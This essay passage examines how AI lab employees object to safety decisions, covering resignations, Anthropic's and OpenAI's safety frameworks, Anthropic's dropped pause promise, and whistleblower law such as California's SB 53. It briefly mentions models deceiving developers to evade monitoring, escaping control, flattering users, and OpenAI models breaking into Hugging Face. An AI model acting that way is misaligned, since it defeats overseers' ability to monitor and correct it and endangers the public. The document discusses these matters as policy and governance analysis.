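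Publicity probably helped too. Sceptics noticed that the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his thread appeared. The timing shows that he planned the announcement with the newspaper, as many people would, but it has no bearing on whether he was right. An employee who wants to keep their job can rarely prepare a public criticism this way.

### A quieter resignation

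Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026. The American Bazaar quotes his letter as saying that "the world is in peril", from AI and biological weapons but also from "a whole series of interconnected crises". He wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". About a million people viewed his post.

Sharma had run a safety team, so he was better placed than Coxon to say whether Anthropic's safeguards were adequate, but his letter was vaguer. He wrote that "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", which armageddonprose, in *Anthropic 'Head of the Safeguards Research Team' Resigns*, took to mean abandoning safety concerns to stay competitive. The sentence doesn't specify what the pressures were or whether anyone gave in to them, so a manager who wanted to fix the problem would not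 have known where to start.

Coxon named the companies, described the incentive he thought was driving them and suggested a remedy, so colleagues had definite claims to endorse or reject. That may explain part of the difference in attention. But Sharma also left before the summer's incidents, and the two resignations differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered.

Their jobs also differed. Coxon's work made models more capable, so by leaving he took a little help away from the race he objected to. Sharma worked on safety, so his departure left Anthropic with less safety research if it couldn't easily replace him. A worried researcher in pretraining therefore has a stronger reason to resign than an equally worried one in safeguards, even if both would get the same publicity. Coxon also left the AI industry, while Leike took his skills from OpenAI to Anthropic, where he could keep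 arguing for safety.

### What happens to those left behind?

A person who resigns can no longer object from inside, and the effect on a team can be large if many of its critics leave. Suppose 30 people in a team of 100 are willing to object to a dangerous decision, and 15 of them resign. If one in ten of their replacements is willing to object, the team ends up with 16.5 willing objectors on average. If three in ten are willing, as in the original team, the average is still only 19.5, because everyone who left was willing to object and most of the replacements aren't. The lab would have to fill all 15 posts with willing objectors to get back to 30.

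Repeated departures shrink the share of objectors further. If half the remaining objectors leave again and three in ten replacements are willing to object, the share drops from 19.5% to 12.7%, and to 8.2% after a third round. If only one in ten replacements is willing, it drops from 16.5% to 9.1% and then to 5.0%. Managers could see fewer objections over these years without having punished anybody or become any more careful.

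Who replaces the staff who resign depends partly on what candidates hear about earlier departures. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because it was known for some responsible practice. If Coxon's posts persuade worried candidates to go elsewhere, fewer of the replacements will be willing to object. Amodei's open agreement with Coxon could have the opposite effect by reassuring candidates that they could speak freely.

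Departures can also embolden the people who stay. In the team with 16.5 objectors, another 13 or 14 people would have to become willing to speak to bring the share of objectors back to 30%. Coxon's resignation removed one person from a company with thousands of employees, and at least three of them then expressed public support, so Anthropic may have gained more open critics than it lost. But Hubinger, and perhaps the others, would probably have been willing to object anyway. If so, the resignation only made existing critics visible.

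Resigning may also make colleagues' threats to leave more believable, though the person who resigns can no longer make that threat. A manager who has just lost a researcher over safety has more reason to take the next threat to leave seriously, provided the researcher making it is hard to replace. Those who remain therefore have the most influence soon after a resignation, if they have a specific request. Hubinger, Marks and Benton publicly agreed with Coxon's description of the danger, but the posts that made news did not say what Anthropic would have to change for them to stay.

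Those who stay also keep access to information. Coxon can describe the models he worked on until September 2026, but he won't see test results for their successors, so his knowledge will soon be out of date. If a later model behaves dangerously, someone still at the lab will have to notice and report it.

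## What do published safety frameworks promise employees who object?

In its safety framework, Anthropic promises to investigate staff reports that it has broken its own rules, tell the board about them, and protect the people who make them. OpenAI puts most of its promises to staff in a separate policy. Neither company promises that an objection will delay a release.

### The clauses on staff

Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, lets staff report "potential noncompliance" anonymously or by name and choose who receives the report. Possible recipients include the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, and an executive who doesn't report to that officer. If the report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must sit on the board.

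Anthropic must then investigate promptly, correct any problem it confirms and keep a record. The board gets quarterly updates on these reports, confirmed or not, and prompt notice of any confirmed violation that involves a material safety risk, but Anthropic can choose whether to tell the public.

Anthropic also promises not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage employees, candidates or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns about it. Any non-disparagement clause it offers must leave people free to raise such concerns and to reveal that the clause exists. OpenAI's old exit agreements, which forbade all criticism and were secret, would meet neither condition. But Anthropic's promise covers only safety concerns, so a clause could still stop a former employee from criticising, say, its political donations.

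The reporting channel is similarly narrow. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) notes that Anthropic's detailed reporting policy covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy and isn't a complete whistleblowing policy. Other misconduct falls under policies that Anthropic had not published when AIWI wrote. Anonymous reports go through NAVEX, an outside company's reporting system.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets out how the company manages the most severe risks, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how it meets Californian and European legal requirements. The *Frontier Governance Framework* lists "employee escalation" among the ways OpenAI may learn of a safety incident, alongside automated monitoring and user complaints, but that passage doesn't mention anonymous reports or retaliation. For details on who decides what, the framework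 refers readers to an appendix of the *Preparedness Framework*, which sends employees who suspect a violation to the company's Raising Concerns Policy. OpenAI could therefore change the protections for staff without revising either framework.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous reports | Yes | Left to a separate policy |
| Protection from retaliation | Yes | Left to a separate policy |
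| Route to the board | Quarterly updates on reports; a board member receives complaints about the responsible officer | A board committee oversees risk decisions |
| Limits on non-disparagement terms | Yes, for safety concerns | None in the frameworks |
| Objection delays a release | No | No |

The other large labs offered less in the frameworks they published in 2025. xAI's promise concerned outside reporting. It told employees that they had whistleblower protections if they warned government agencies of an imminent threat to public safety. Google DeepMind and Meta focused on dangerous capabilities and which managers would review them, and set out no procedure for employees who disagreed. Their staff may well have good channels under general company policies, but those policies are not specific to complaints about dangerous models.

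### SaferAI's scores

The most thorough comparison comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published each company's score on every criterion, with supporting quotations and suggested improvements, so readers can dispute any score.

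The frameworks scored poorly overall. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%; the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

A few companies scored much higher on speak-up culture, meaning the conditions that let staff report problems without fear. Anthropic and the Emirati technology company G42 each got 90%, and xAI got 75%. But few companies described anyone with the authority to challenge management. Anthropic scored 75% on having a senior executive dedicated to risk, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft got 25% for mentioning a similar role without much detail. The median was 0%. Seven of the 12 companies scored 0% on involving internal auditors, who check whether a company's controls work.

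G42's 90% and 25% illustrate the gap. A company can let everyone report a problem and still have nobody outside the chain of command who could act on it. A company also risks less money by promising to listen than by appointing an independent risk officer, who might one day refuse to approve a profitable model.

Stelling and colleagues scored only written commitments, so a lab could get 90% even if its employees were too frightened to report anything. A lab where employees argued openly could get zero if it had never written a rule about dissent. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, described something like this second case in their letter to the company's safety leadership, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They recalled a workplace where they could disagree openly, and asked for well-defined procedures to protect that freedom.

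The scores also predate the 2026 revisions. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* kept the clauses on staff and made them more detailed. The 2025 version already let staff report anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. According to the company's log of changes, the rewrite added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. This helps employees who are unsure and don't want to make a formal accusation over what may be a misunderstanding.

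In July, however, Anthropic reduced what most employees can see. Its Risk Reports, published every three to six months, describe the dangers of its models and explain why it thinks the benefits justify them. All staff with regular clearance used to be entitled to the full version. Now the required minimum is 200 employees, about 3.6% of the 5,600 people who listed the company as their employer on LinkedIn that month. The rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said the company had grown and some information was now too sensitive to share so widely, which is reasonable given the threat of theft. But it also relies on employees who have read the full report to object if the public version leaves out too much, and there may now be far fewer of them.

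### Why a specific rule helps

An employee who thinks a model is too dangerous usually disagrees with managers about a forecast, and managers can always answer that they see the risk differently. A framework may let the employee argue instead that the company has broken its own rule. In the simple model of speaking up, this should raise *p*, the chance of changing the decision, because the employee only has to prove that a stated condition was met. It may also lower *r*, the personal risk, because holding colleagues to company policy looks less like disloyalty.

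This works only if the rule is specific. The Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to having safeguards during development, not just before release, once a model reaches a "Critical" level of capability. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Fortune (2026) that the internal model looked "awfully like" one that had met the critical criteria for hacking. Calvin had only public information, but an employee with the test results could have made the same argument in much more detail or shown that it was wrong.

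A lab can also change a rule that starts to constrain it. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework after its Astra model came close to the critical threshold for hacking. The revision could make the rules stricter. OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documents should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and that it was working on a framework to codify this. If OpenAI follows through, dissenters can look for faults in a written argument, which is easier than contesting an unwritten judgement.

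The rules are less specific about loss of control, the danger that worries many safety-minded recruits most, than about hacking. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework defines its top hacking tier as a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. People can disagree about what counts as "many", but they can test for this ability. OpenAI calls its tiers for loss of control "exploratory", except where they concern AI improving itself, and it has yet to set tiers for harmful manipulation. Even when a tier is clear, OpenAI decides whether a model has reached it through a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, so a bad test result doesn't settle the question.

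Anthropic has tried to define one such danger precisely: the automation of AI research. Its threshold is met if AI could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects the rate of progress to double, plausibly because of AI. For example, if a combined measure of computing power and better methods would normally grow ninefold in a year, doubling the rate would mean two years' progress in one, or 81-fold growth (9 × 9).

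In July, Anthropic clarified that the definition's second test isn't met when overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI. An employee could therefore prove that Claude did most of the research without proving that the company had crossed the threshold. In November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Staff can't easily confirm or refute a judgement about expectations.

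Outside reviewers have the same difficulty with vague commitments. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, warn that a review can become a box-ticking exercise if a commitment is so loose that almost any behaviour satisfies it. They recommend replacing optional wording with "if-then" commitments, which Holden Karnofsky wrote about in 2024, before joining Anthropic. A lab that says it "may" consult outside experts can decide not to without breaking its commitment, but not if it has said it will consult them when a model passes a certain test.

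### Following a report through Anthropic

Suppose an engineer at Anthropic reads in the latest Risk Report that the company monitors everything a certain model does internally. The engineer then discovers that a software fault has left half of the model's work unmonitored for two months.

1. **Finding the rule.** Anthropic has promised to keep its practices in line with its Risk Reports, or to track and report noteworthy deviations. The engineer can ask informally whether the gap counts as a violation.
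2. **Reporting.** The engineer submits a report, with or without a name. If they suspect that the Responsible Scaling Officer knew about the gap, they can choose another executive, and a board member must be among the recipients.
3. **Investigation.** Anthropic must look into it "promptly", but sets no deadline. Its own people investigate.
4. **Outcome.** If they confirm the violation, Anthropic must take "appropriate and proportional" action. It must also notify the board promptly if the gap involved a material safety risk. Otherwise the board hears in the next quarterly update.

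Anthropic could fairly reply at the third step that it hasn't broken the policy yet, because it generally discloses deviations in the next Risk Report, which may be months away. In that case, the engineer would have helped fix the fault without proving a violation, and the board would still learn about the engineer's report. Meanwhile, Anthropic could release the model unless a manager chose to wait.

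A colleague who thinks the same model is too dangerous to release would get much less from this channel, because releasing it may not break any rule. Their best formal opportunity to object is the internal criticism that Anthropic invites on each draft Risk Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer read the criticism and make the final decision. They also pass the criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, normally after the decision.

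The one exception is that the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger already posed by rivals. Showing that the company relies heavily on this argument would give both bodies a veto, so an objector may achieve more that way than by repeating that the model is dangerous.

At OpenAI, a group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends safeguards. The company's leaders accept or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the leaders. An employee who fears that a model has reached a critical threshold would first need to persuade the advisory group. If the leaders overruled the group, the employee would have to rely on the board committee to intervene.

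### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Many worried recruits valued Anthropic's commitment to pause above any other rule. The company's original 2023 policy set capability levels and the safeguards each would require. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. This commitment didn't depend on what rivals did.

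Anthropic removed it on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and correct what hadn't. The new policy separates what the company will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. It will grade itself on the public goals in its safety roadmap, but says they are not "hard commitments".

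Anthropic's main reason was that the total danger depends on what every developer does. If the careful developers stopped while others carried on, it argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet.

Anthropic replaced the old promise with two narrower ones for models that cross its threshold for automated research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can make such a case and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs.

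The second condition is hard to meet even if every lab is careful. Suppose Anthropic has four relevant competitors and an 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each. If those chances are independent, the chance of getting it about all four is only about 41% (0.8⁴). In the other 59% of cases, this promise would not require a delay. Outside evaluators at every lab would raise these chances.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said the original policy had always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to the harm that chatbots already do. Khlaaf called the February change a "strategic announcement to show that they're open for business", and said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" that no longer served its interests. Khlaaf is inferring the motive, but Anthropic's explanation also involves commercial pressure, since a company that paused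 alone would fall behind its rivals.

It is harder to judge whether a promise to stop unilaterally was worth having. If Anthropic would have abandoned the promise as soon as it became difficult to keep, the old policy misled people and the new one is more honest. But committing in advance is meant to make giving in harder. Employees and critics could have pointed to the rule, and the company would have had to break it publicly or change it under scrutiny. Anthropic avoided that choice by changing the rule before the situation arose.

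The change became part of a wider dispute in November. On the 18th, the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, released a statement it had organised that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision, and counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they can't all have objected for the same reason. The statement is better evidence of lost trust among the people Anthropic recruits from than of what happens inside the company.

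On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company had said in April that it could pause whenever it thought fit. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that criticism from safety advocates was growing and that the company's shares rose on the news. The rise doesn't support the fear that investors would punish a company for holding back, though one day's share price is weak evidence.

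The pause shows that Anthropic can still stop without a rule requiring it to. Employees who doubted that the strongest models were safe to release presumably welcomed the pause. But it covers release, not training, and the managers who chose it can end it whenever they like.

In 2025, people who joined because of the old commitment could have argued that a required safeguard was missing and that the company therefore had to stop. Now they must show that Anthropic has a clear lead, prove something about its rivals, or persuade its leaders to stop voluntarily. They can't use the reporting channel to complain about the change itself, because amending the policy doesn't violate it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Employees have no vote, and Anthropic doesn't have to publish a change before the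 day it takes effect.

Employees who object keep the right to criticise the change publicly, and they may get a new rule to rely on. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic is preparing a policy on how fast AI research should go. The important detail for objectors will be whether the policy names a condition under which Anthropic must slow down even if nobody else does.

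### Will staff be frank with outside reviewers?

Labs increasingly ask outsiders to check whether they keep their commitments. Besides admitting outside evaluators, Anthropic has promised a third-party review, about once a year, of whether it followed its policy's main procedures. Like METR at OpenAI, these reviewers will depend on what employees choose to tell them.

Homewood and colleagues expect some employees to keep concerns to themselves. Employees may fear retaliation or doubt that speaking up would help. They may also want to protect their pay, especially when a successful launch would raise the value of everyone's shares. In one experiment the researchers cite, people given a collective reward were willing to be dishonest as a group. Employees may also worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement, or about creating evidence that could be used in court to show the company knew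 of a danger and did nothing.

This evidence comes from other industries and from experiments, and some of it supports the opposite conclusion. Homewood and colleagues also cite research suggesting that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they had kept from senior management. An outside reviewer doesn't decide anyone's promotion and may seem more likely to act.

The researchers suggest that companies run anonymous surveys, arrange private interviews that staff can trust to stay anonymous, and strengthen whistleblower protections. Managers could also explain exactly what confidentiality agreements cover and what they expect staff to share, which would be especially useful at OpenAI after the October dismissals. The researchers also propose bonuses for compliance and penalties for noncompliance. The penalties could backfire if employees lost money whenever a reviewer found a violation,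 because they would then have a reason to hide violations. Rewarding people who disclose problems would be safer.

Even a modest increase in frankness could matter. Suppose a reviewer interviews five employees who all know about a violation, and each has a 10% chance of mentioning it. If they decide independently, the reviewer has a 41% chance of hearing about it (1 − 0.9⁵). If credible anonymity raises each person's chance to 30%, the reviewer's chance rises to 83%. But if the five have agreed to say nothing, interviewing more members of the same team won't help. The reviewer would do better to talk to people who recently left the team and no longer depend on its members' goodwill.

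## Which employees does whistleblower law protect, and for what?

Whistleblower law now protects many lab employees who tell a manager or the authorities that their company has broken its own safety framework. Employees have much less protection if they think a model is dangerous but can't point to a broken rule, or if they take their concern to an outside evaluator.

### The gap in the older laws

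Most US whistleblower laws protect people who report a violation of the law. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that this can leave out employees who report dangerous but legal conduct. For example, a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy may be taking an obvious risk without breaking any law, so an employee who reports it may have no protection. Governor Gavin Newsom had commissioned the report after vetoing a stricter AI safety bill in 2024.

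The OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees who signed the June 2024 open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", complained that ordinary whistleblower law didn't protect them. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that the law didn't help because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act does cover warnings of a "substantial and specific danger", but only from government employees. Private-sector workers depend on federal laws about particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud, and on state laws that vary widely.

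### What employees in California can report

California's SB 53 partly closes the gap by turning labs' voluntary promises into legal duties. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law's text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a "large frontier developer" to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The term covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. A lab that breaks its framework therefore breaks state law, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. An employee who reports this is reporting illegal conduct, even though the lab wrote the rule.

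Employees' protection still depends on how the lab worded the rule. If the framework requires a certain test and the lab skips it, the violation is clear. If the framework calls only for a "holistic judgment", an employee who merely thinks that managers judged poorly would struggle to show reasonable cause to believe they had broken the rule. A lab can also amend the rule before acting. SB 53 requires the lab to publish a material change and the reasons for it within 30 days, but nobody outside the company has to approve the change.

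SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. An employee could cite this rule if a lab hid an alarming test result when it described a model publicly.

Some employees can report a danger even when the lab has broken no rule, but only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the lab's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

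Many reasonable objections fall outside this definition. The testers who doubted the flattering version of GPT-4o could not have relied on the definition, because any harm would have been spread over many separate conversations. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so it gives little protection to an employee who opposes a military contract.

Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. In either case, child safety would probably not have counted as a catastrophic risk under SB 53.

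### Does the law protect researchers who train models?

SB 53 itself protects only a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include deaths or injuries from a model escaping control, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, would almost certainly have qualified. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, probably wouldn't have unless his duties included managing these risks. An engineer who retrains models that deceive their monitors could argue that the work counts as "addressing" a risk, and courts must interpret the act liberally.

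Researchers outside the covered group still have some protection. An older California law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, generally protects employees from retaliation for reporting violations of the law to certain recipients, and SB 53 expressly preserves it. A pretraining researcher could therefore tell a state agency that the lab had broken its framework. But neither law protects that researcher for reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no rule, and Coxon's complaint about Anthropic was largely about this kind of danger.

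Contractors have less protection than employees. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, lists their removal from the whistleblower section among the changes made in response to the bill's opponents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments for narrowing who was eligible. "Illusion" is a fair description for contractors, such as people a lab hires temporarily to attack a model before release, but it is too strong for employees, who can use the older law when they know of a violation.

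### Anonymous reports and lawsuits

SB 53 requires large labs to give covered employees a way to report internally and anonymously. Each month, the lab must update the person who made the report on its investigation and what it has done. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. It doesn't have to finish the investigation by a deadline or delay a release in the meantime. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) credits the law with recognising that staff need a secure channel and regular reminders of their rights.

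Covered employees can also call the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual summary of these employees' reports. This could provide the first regular figures on how often safety staff report to the state.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and SB 53 makes the case easier to win. Suppose a covered employee reports that the lab violated its safety framework, and a month later the lab dismisses them, saying they mishandled files. The employee must first show that their report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The lab must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a stricter standard, that it would have dismissed them anyway.

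This would help in a dispute like Jasmine Wang's if the company had given other people only a warning for the same mistake. But the employee would first need to have made a protected report. A court can grant temporary relief while the case continues, and in deciding whether to, it must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees. An employee who wins can recover lawyers' fees.

SB 53 doesn't pay whistleblowers. Beri and Baker recommend that AI whistleblowers get a share of any penalty, perhaps the 10–30% that US financial regulators pay. At the maximum penalty of $1 million, that would be $100,000 to $300,000 per violation. The upper figure is about a year's pay for one of Anthropic's misuse analysts, and many employees have far more than that in unvested shares. At least 87% of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied appeared to have moral motives, so safety-minded recruits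 may not need a reward to want to report, but it could help them afford to.

### Other states, Europe and Congress

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Whom it protects | What they can report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Safety staff; an older law covers other employees | Breaches of the act, including a broken framework; catastrophic dangers (safety staff only) |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Nobody; an older law applies | Nothing specific to AI |
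| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Safety staff, and other employees through an amended older law | Breaches of the act; dangers to the public |
| EU AI Act | In force in stages | People covered by the EU's Whistleblower Directive | Breaches of the AI Act |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Proposed | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law involving AI; dangers to the public; security lapses |

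**New York** legislators removed the whistleblower section from the RAISE Act before passing it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* lists whistleblower protections in the amended version, which became law in March 2026. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, a law firm's comparison from July 2026, found none. New York employees still have the state's general whistleblower law, which Sayidali and colleagues call an exception because it doesn't require a violation of the law. In this respect, a pretraining researcher there may have better protection than one in California.

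**Illinois** is another exception. Its general Whistleblower Act (Illinois General Assembly, *Public Act 0538*) protects any employee who in good faith tells a manager or a government agency about a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if the danger isn't catastrophic. SB 315 adds a ban on retaliation against employees who disclose violations of the new AI act. It copies California's definition of a covered employee and its anonymous channel, but not its rules on proof and lawyers' fees. Davis Wright Tremaine wrongly presents the channel as going beyond California's. The AI act creates no private right to sue, so an employee who wanted to sue would have to rely on the Whistleblower Act. Most OpenAI and Anthropic staff would probably rely on California's law instead, because both companies are based in San Francisco.

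The European Union's AI Act builds on the Whistleblower Directive of 2019, which also covers contractors and former workers. Bommasani and colleagues note that people can also complain to a market surveillance authority, a public body that enforces the act. These provisions were scheduled to apply from August 2026. They concern infringements of the act, so an employee who reported that a lab had broken its own safety framework would have to connect the breach to one of the act's duties.

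The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would close more of the gap than SB 53 does. It would protect people in any job who report a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress, or someone at the company with authority to act. The bill also covers security lapses that could let someone steal the most advanced AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2023 memo about OpenAI's security concerned this danger, but he sent it to board members, whom the bill doesn't specifically name.

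An employee who won under the bill would get their job back with the same seniority, twice the back pay they were owed, and compensation. Someone on $400,000 a year who was out of work for 18 months would receive $1.2 million in back pay instead of $600,000. The bill doesn't specify whether back pay includes shares that would have vested in that time, which could be worth more. Employers could not use a contract to make employees give up these rights or go to private arbitration first.

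Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, and LegisLetter's *S. 1792* shows no action on it beyond referral to a committee by June 2026. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered almost the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave the text its best chance of a vote, and in August they still described both versions as proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three broader bills on frontier AI that were before Congress in December. None of them would override stronger state laws, so California's protections could survive if one passed.

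### Telling an outside evaluator

Suppose a safety researcher in California learns that their lab will release a model tomorrow without a biological-weapons test that its framework requires. The researcher tells a contact at METR and sends them the internal test plan. The lab finds out and fires the researcher.

The subject of the message qualifies for protection because breaking the framework would violate SB 53. The researcher's reasonable belief that nobody had run the test would be enough, even if another team had quietly run it.

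But SB 53 protects covered employees only when they tell the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. METR is a private evaluator, so it isn't on this list, even if the lab invited it in. The law would have protected the researcher if they had sent the same warning to their manager, the attorney general, or an evaluator that was part of the federal government.

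The recipient also determines whether the lab can enforce a confidentiality agreement. SB 53 forbids labs from using contracts to stop covered employees from making protected reports, so the agreement could not have kept the researcher from warning the attorney general. The agreement still applies to the message to METR. If the lab had authorised staff to share test plans with METR, the researcher may have done nothing wrong, but their defence would rest on that permission, not on whistleblower law.

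Even an employee who reports to the right person should be careful with documents. SB 53 protects the disclosure of "information" without specifying how many confidential files an employee may copy. Describing the missing test and telling the attorney general which records to request would be safer than copying them. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also gives people immunity from trade-secret liability if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation. California exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests, and officials must consider trade secrets and security before passing the reports on.

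Suppose the researcher told their manager on Monday and METR on Tuesday, and the lab dismissed them on Wednesday. Only the report to the manager was protected. The researcher would argue that this report contributed to the dismissal, while the lab would answer that it dismisses anyone who sends internal plans to outsiders. The outcome could depend on how the lab handled earlier cases of unauthorised sharing. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni might face a similar argument if they sued OpenAI, but they would first have to identify a protected report.

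The researcher might have more protection in Illinois. Its new ban on retaliation doesn't list permitted recipients, so it may cover a disclosure to METR. Its general whistleblower law also protects some reports to supervisors at organisations that have a contract with the employer. But the new ban hasn't taken effect, so no court has interpreted it. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the duty to follow a framework starts only in January 2028. Until then, a lab that broke its framework would not be violating that part of the Illinois law.

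Legislators could add outside evaluators to California's list. Evaluators may understand technical evidence better than an attorney general's staff. But dangerous information could leak from each new recipient. A law could limit this risk by protecting only disclosures to evaluators the lab has already given access, on subjects they are there to examine.

### Can a recruit enforce a spoken promise?

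Suppose a recruiter tells a researcher, "You'll have a real say in whether we release our models." If the researcher joins and nobody consults them, they would probably struggle to sue for breach of contract, because "a real say" could mean a vote, a meeting or the right to send an email. Offer letters also often state that they replace anything discussed earlier, and most US employers can dismiss staff without giving a reason. A promise of a particular job title or a fixed amount of computing power would be easier to enforce, especially if it were in writing.

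The researcher might instead claim that the recruiter misled them. Section 970 of California's Labor Code forbids employers from using knowingly false statements, spoken or written, about the kind or character of a job to persuade people to move for it. Those who suffer losses can claim double damages. This could help someone who moved to San Francisco for a safety job that the recruiter knew didn't exist.

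A promise of influence is harder to challenge because the researcher would have to prove that the recruiter knew it was false when making it. A lab that changed its mind a year later would not have lied. Private messages would be the best evidence. Ilya Sutskever's 2016 email about openness is the sort that could reveal what a company's leaders really expected, although it doesn't show that anyone lied to a recruit about their job.

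In New York, a misleading job description may also affect whether a recruit has to repay a signing bonus. The state's Trapped at Work Act, which takes effect on 19 December 2026, restricts contracts that make employees pay their employer if they leave, according to Reed Smith's *New York Amends the Trapped at Work Act to Clarify Employers' Obligations*. Employers can still reclaim some bonuses, but not if they misrepresented the job. Cooley's *New York Enacts New Employment Laws* (2026) warns that the meaning of "misrepresentation" is unclear. A researcher who quit because they never got the influence they were promised could argue that they should keep the bonus. Winning would make it cheaper to leave, but it would not give the researcher a say over the lab's models.
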